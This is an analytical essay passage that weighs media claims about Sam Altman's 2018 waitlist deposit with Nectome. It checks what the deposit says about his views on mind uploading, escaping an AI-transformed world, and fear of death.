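In 2018, Fortune and other outlets presented Altman as an investor and the president of Y Combinator. Since ChatGPT made him famous, writers have described him as the head of OpenAI when retelling the story of the deposit, and have treated it as a clue to what he wants from AI. They have added almost no new facts about it. They have inferred that Altman is still on the waitlist, that he expects uploading to work, that he is preparing to escape the world AI will make, and that a wish to avoid death drives his work.

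### Coverage since 2023

On November 23, 2023, Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, posted a link to *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* and commented in one sentence that Silicon Valley seemed to be "devolving into competing branches of a singularity cult". The singularity is the point at which AI begins to improve itself and progress becomes too fast to predict. Bjarnason did not mention Altman, but he read an article about brain preservation as one about beliefs about AI.

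The story returned in April 2026 with Altman at its center. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* introduced him as OpenAI's chief executive and described him in the present tense as being on the waitlist, although it dated his deposit to 2018 and called it refundable. The article also said there were no widely confirmed updates showing that Nectome had moved beyond the experimental stage, although Song had begun selling preservations the month before. It cited New Scientist's report on preserved mammal brains but attributed the work to scientists using a method similar to Nectome's, when Nectome had done the experiments itself.

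On April 12, Darrouzet (2026) conceded in *Neuralink, Mind Uploads, And Digital Gods*, a religious opinion piece in the Dallas Express, that the deposit was "old news" but thought it revealed "a mindset still shaping today's AI revolution". On September 6 the radio host Kim Komando wrote in a headline that Altman had "paid to have his brain uploaded". In the text of *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, she wrote more accurately that he had put down $10,000 for a place on a wait list (Komando, 2026). She grouped him with Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink had put chips in 21 people's brains, and the investor Peter Thiel.

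These popular pieces show how the story spread, but they are not evidence about Altman's plans, because their writers relied on the 2018 reports.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, has made a more serious argument about the deposit. In *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, which Truthdig published by April 28, Torres (2026) wrote that Altman had signed up with Nectome "to have his brain digitized when he dies" and was "preparing to become an AI himself". Torres repeated the claim in The Nation on July 7, in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). Both essays misdescribe the deposit, since Nectome planned to store brains and never offered to digitize one. But Torres also quotes several of Altman's other remarks, which are better evidence of his beliefs than the deposit is.

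### Whether he is still on the list

The only evidence that Altman is still on the waitlist is that nobody has reported him leaving it. *The Altman Protocol*, a 2026 Substack essay by wildemindpress, calls him the most prominent of about 25 wealthy people on the list. That count dates from March 2018 and was out of date by January 2019, when Begley reported 30 people.

The waitlist may no longer exist. Nectome had promised depositors first access, but in March 2026 it offered its pre-sale to anyone who could pay. Song's announcement in *Less Dead* does not mention the earlier depositors or give them special terms. She told one reader that Nectome had no memberships and that people would buy preservations in advance or when they needed them.

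Even if Nectome still holds Altman's $10,000, that would be weak evidence of his intentions, because he left a larger deposit with Tesla for years before asking for it back. Electrek's *Sam Altman tried to cancel his Tesla Roadster, but he was ghosted* (2025) describes his attempt to recover $50,000 he had put down on the car, which Tesla unveiled in 2017 and promised for 2020. He could have forgotten the Nectome deposit, or reclaimed it without telling anyone.

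### Whether he expects uploading to work

Altman has talked about merging with AI for a decade. His fullest account is *The Merge*, a blog post from December 7, 2017, three months before the Nectome profile. He wrote that a merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. The table lists the post alongside his other remarks. Torres is the source for all of those remarks except the one from 2018.

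| Date | Where | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The New Yorker | Uploading is the "full-on-crazy version of the merge", and "I'd love that" |
| December 2017 | *The Merge* | A merge is "probably our best-case scenario" |
| March 2018 | MIT Technology Review | He assumes his brain will be uploaded |
| 2025 | Blog post | "The singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly" |
| 2026 | The New Yorker | Winning means that "people crazy uplevel" |
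| May 2026 | Twitter | OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people" |

Altman mentions uploading only in the remarks from 2016 and 2018. In 2016 he said what he would like, and in 2018 he made a prediction. Together, these remarks are good evidence that in 2018 he expected uploading to work. Torres writes, in the present tense, that Altman believes uploading will become feasible in the near future, but Altman predicted in 2018, when he was 32, that it would happen within his lifetime. He neither repeats nor retracts that prediction in the later remarks.

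In the Truthdig essay, Torres treats "merge" and "uplevel" as other words for uploading. According to Torres, Altman's post describes humans and superhuman AI as two species that both want to dominate, and says they should become one team. Torres argues that because an AI cannot turn into a biological human, humans must turn into digital beings. These would be a new species, so Torres concludes that Altman's best case is human extinction.

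The inference from "one team" to digital beings is Torres's own. Altman wrote that the merge could take many forms, and the two he named were plugging electrodes into our brains and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". In Truthdig, Torres says such a friendship is not a true merge, but in The Nation, Torres counts teenagers' AI companions and students' dependence on chatbots as signs that the merge is under way. If "merge" covers all of these, Altman can keep using the word without expecting anyone to be uploaded.

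His newest venture in this area, Merge Labs, is also meant for living people. It announced its launch on January 15, 2026, with about $250 million in funding. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity", with at least five others, and OpenAI as an investor. The company is working on brain-computer interfaces, which let people control computers with their thoughts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Neuralink implants a chip for this purpose. Waite's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s plan to put AI inside our minds* (2026) reports that Merge Labs hopes to use less invasive means such as ultrasound, and connects the company to the 2017 post.

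A brain-computer interface exchanges signals with working neurons, so it needs a living user and would have no signals to read in a preserved brain. A record of someone's signals also would not supply the connectome that an upload is supposed to need. A person could want both technologies, but wanting one does not suggest wanting the other. Merge Labs is evidence that Altman still takes merging seriously, roughly as he described it in 2017, when he wrote about electrodes.

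### An escape from the world AI will make?

*The Altman Protocol* calls the deposit an "exit ramp" and a hedge against the obsolescence that Altman is engineering for everyone else. In *The Nation*, Torres makes a similar charge against the very rich, citing the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, whose 2022 book *Survival of the Richest* argues that billionaires want to upload their minds to escape a world they are destroying.

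Altman does think AI could end in catastrophe. In 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Neither writer quotes him connecting this belief to his place on the brain-preservation waitlist, though he might conceivably do so. *The Altman Protocol* is also unreliable about the service. It says the $10,000 keeps a surgical team on standby, but the deposit bought a place in line. It also says that Nectome operates while the heart is still beating and stores brains at −135 °C, but Nectome now starts after legal death and plans to store whole bodies at −32 °C.

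Altman's public remarks suggest that he isn't planning a private exit. In 2017 he wanted a team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and in 2026 he told The New Yorker that he wanted the science-fiction future to come true "for all of us". But the head of an AI company has good reasons to talk like this whatever he privately intends, so the remarks deserve only modest weight. Torres replies that the people who own the computers will decide who gets uploaded and will keep most people out. That is a reasonable fear about how uploading would turn out, but it isn't evidence of Altman's plans. Song assured Gizmodo in 2018 that depositors wanted long, healthy lives, which is also evidence against a planned exit, but she was defending her company at the time.

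Nectome's eligibility rules are a stronger objection. The company accepts only people who qualify for medical assistance in dying, which in Oregon means a prognosis of less than six months, so a healthy man cannot use the service to skip the years in which AI transforms the world.

Preservation also offers poor protection against an AI disaster. Harms points out that if AI kills everyone, the preserved people die too, because nobody will be left to revive them. A lesser disaster could also kill them, because people must keep the freezers running until others invent a method of revival and choose to use it. Nectome plans to set aside 100 times the yearly cost of storage for each person and invest the money in something like index funds, which would lose much of their value if the economy collapsed.

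In the comments on *Less Dead*, Song says a preserved body can last more than a month at room temperature, and probably years or even decades, so a temporary breakdown would not necessarily destroy it. She adds that if a war wiped out the company and its money, Nectome's last act would be to move clients who had asked to be kept at all costs into permafrost and cremate the rest.

According to Harms, Nectome plans to ask clients whether they would want to be cremated if the world were falling apart through war, tyranny or AI, in case there is a fate worse than death. The company thus expects some clients would rather be destroyed than kept for a bad future. Torres gives a reason, warning that whoever controls a digital person could torture them forever. *The Altman Protocol* adds that an uploaded mind would depend entirely on the corporation running it. If these fears are justified, being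 preserved would leave Altman more exposed to a future that AI had ruined.

### Avoiding death and building AI

This last inference is based on Altman's deposit, his wish to be uploaded, and his job running a company that is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Torres adds that Altman is among those who expect superintelligence to bring either annihilation or a utopia that includes immortality. Torres then quotes a vaguer statement, in which Altman said only that the good case was "so unbelievably good" that anyone describing it would sound crazy.

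Torres quotes no remark in which Altman gives avoiding death as his reason for building AI. Altman's reason in *The Merge* for wanting to join with AI is that two species competing for dominance will come into conflict. He also argues there that superhuman AI will happen unless humanity destroys itself first. Hudson (2017), replying the day the post appeared, doubted that any merge had begun and objected that Altman was assuming the machines "will want to bring us with them". This is a fair criticism of the plan, but the plan does not mention avoiding death. The omission is only weak evidence against the inference, since people do not always publish their motives.

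The deposit also can't explain why Altman co-founded OpenAI, since he did so before Nectome had a waitlist. An older wish to avoid death could have motivated both decisions, but the deposit is weak evidence of such a wish.

Torres also has a broader theory that does not depend on the deposit. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper in which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, comes from a framework of values with roots in eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. The first is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". Even if Gebru and Torres are right about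 the field, the fact that a belief is common among AI developers does not show that it motivates a particular developer.

Harms also thinks fear of death could affect how powerful people handle AI, but he thinks preservation might help. He worries about what would happen if Altman's child got cancer, or if Xi Jinping became convinced of AI's importance just before receiving a terminal diagnosis. Either man might rush to build a transformative AI because it looked like the only hope of a cure. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, already argue that more than 7,000 people die in every hour of delay. Harms suggests that such people could be more careful if preservation gave them another hope.

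This is a conjecture. Harms has no example of anyone who slowed down for this reason, and he wants Nectome to succeed. The reassurance would work only on someone who trusted the procedure, and Harms expects it to go wrong for many early clients. The reassurance would not ease the fear of a sudden death, because Nectome takes only planned cases. It could even give some parents a new reason to hurry, because a preserved child would still need someone to invent revival, and they might think superintelligence was the quickest way to get it.
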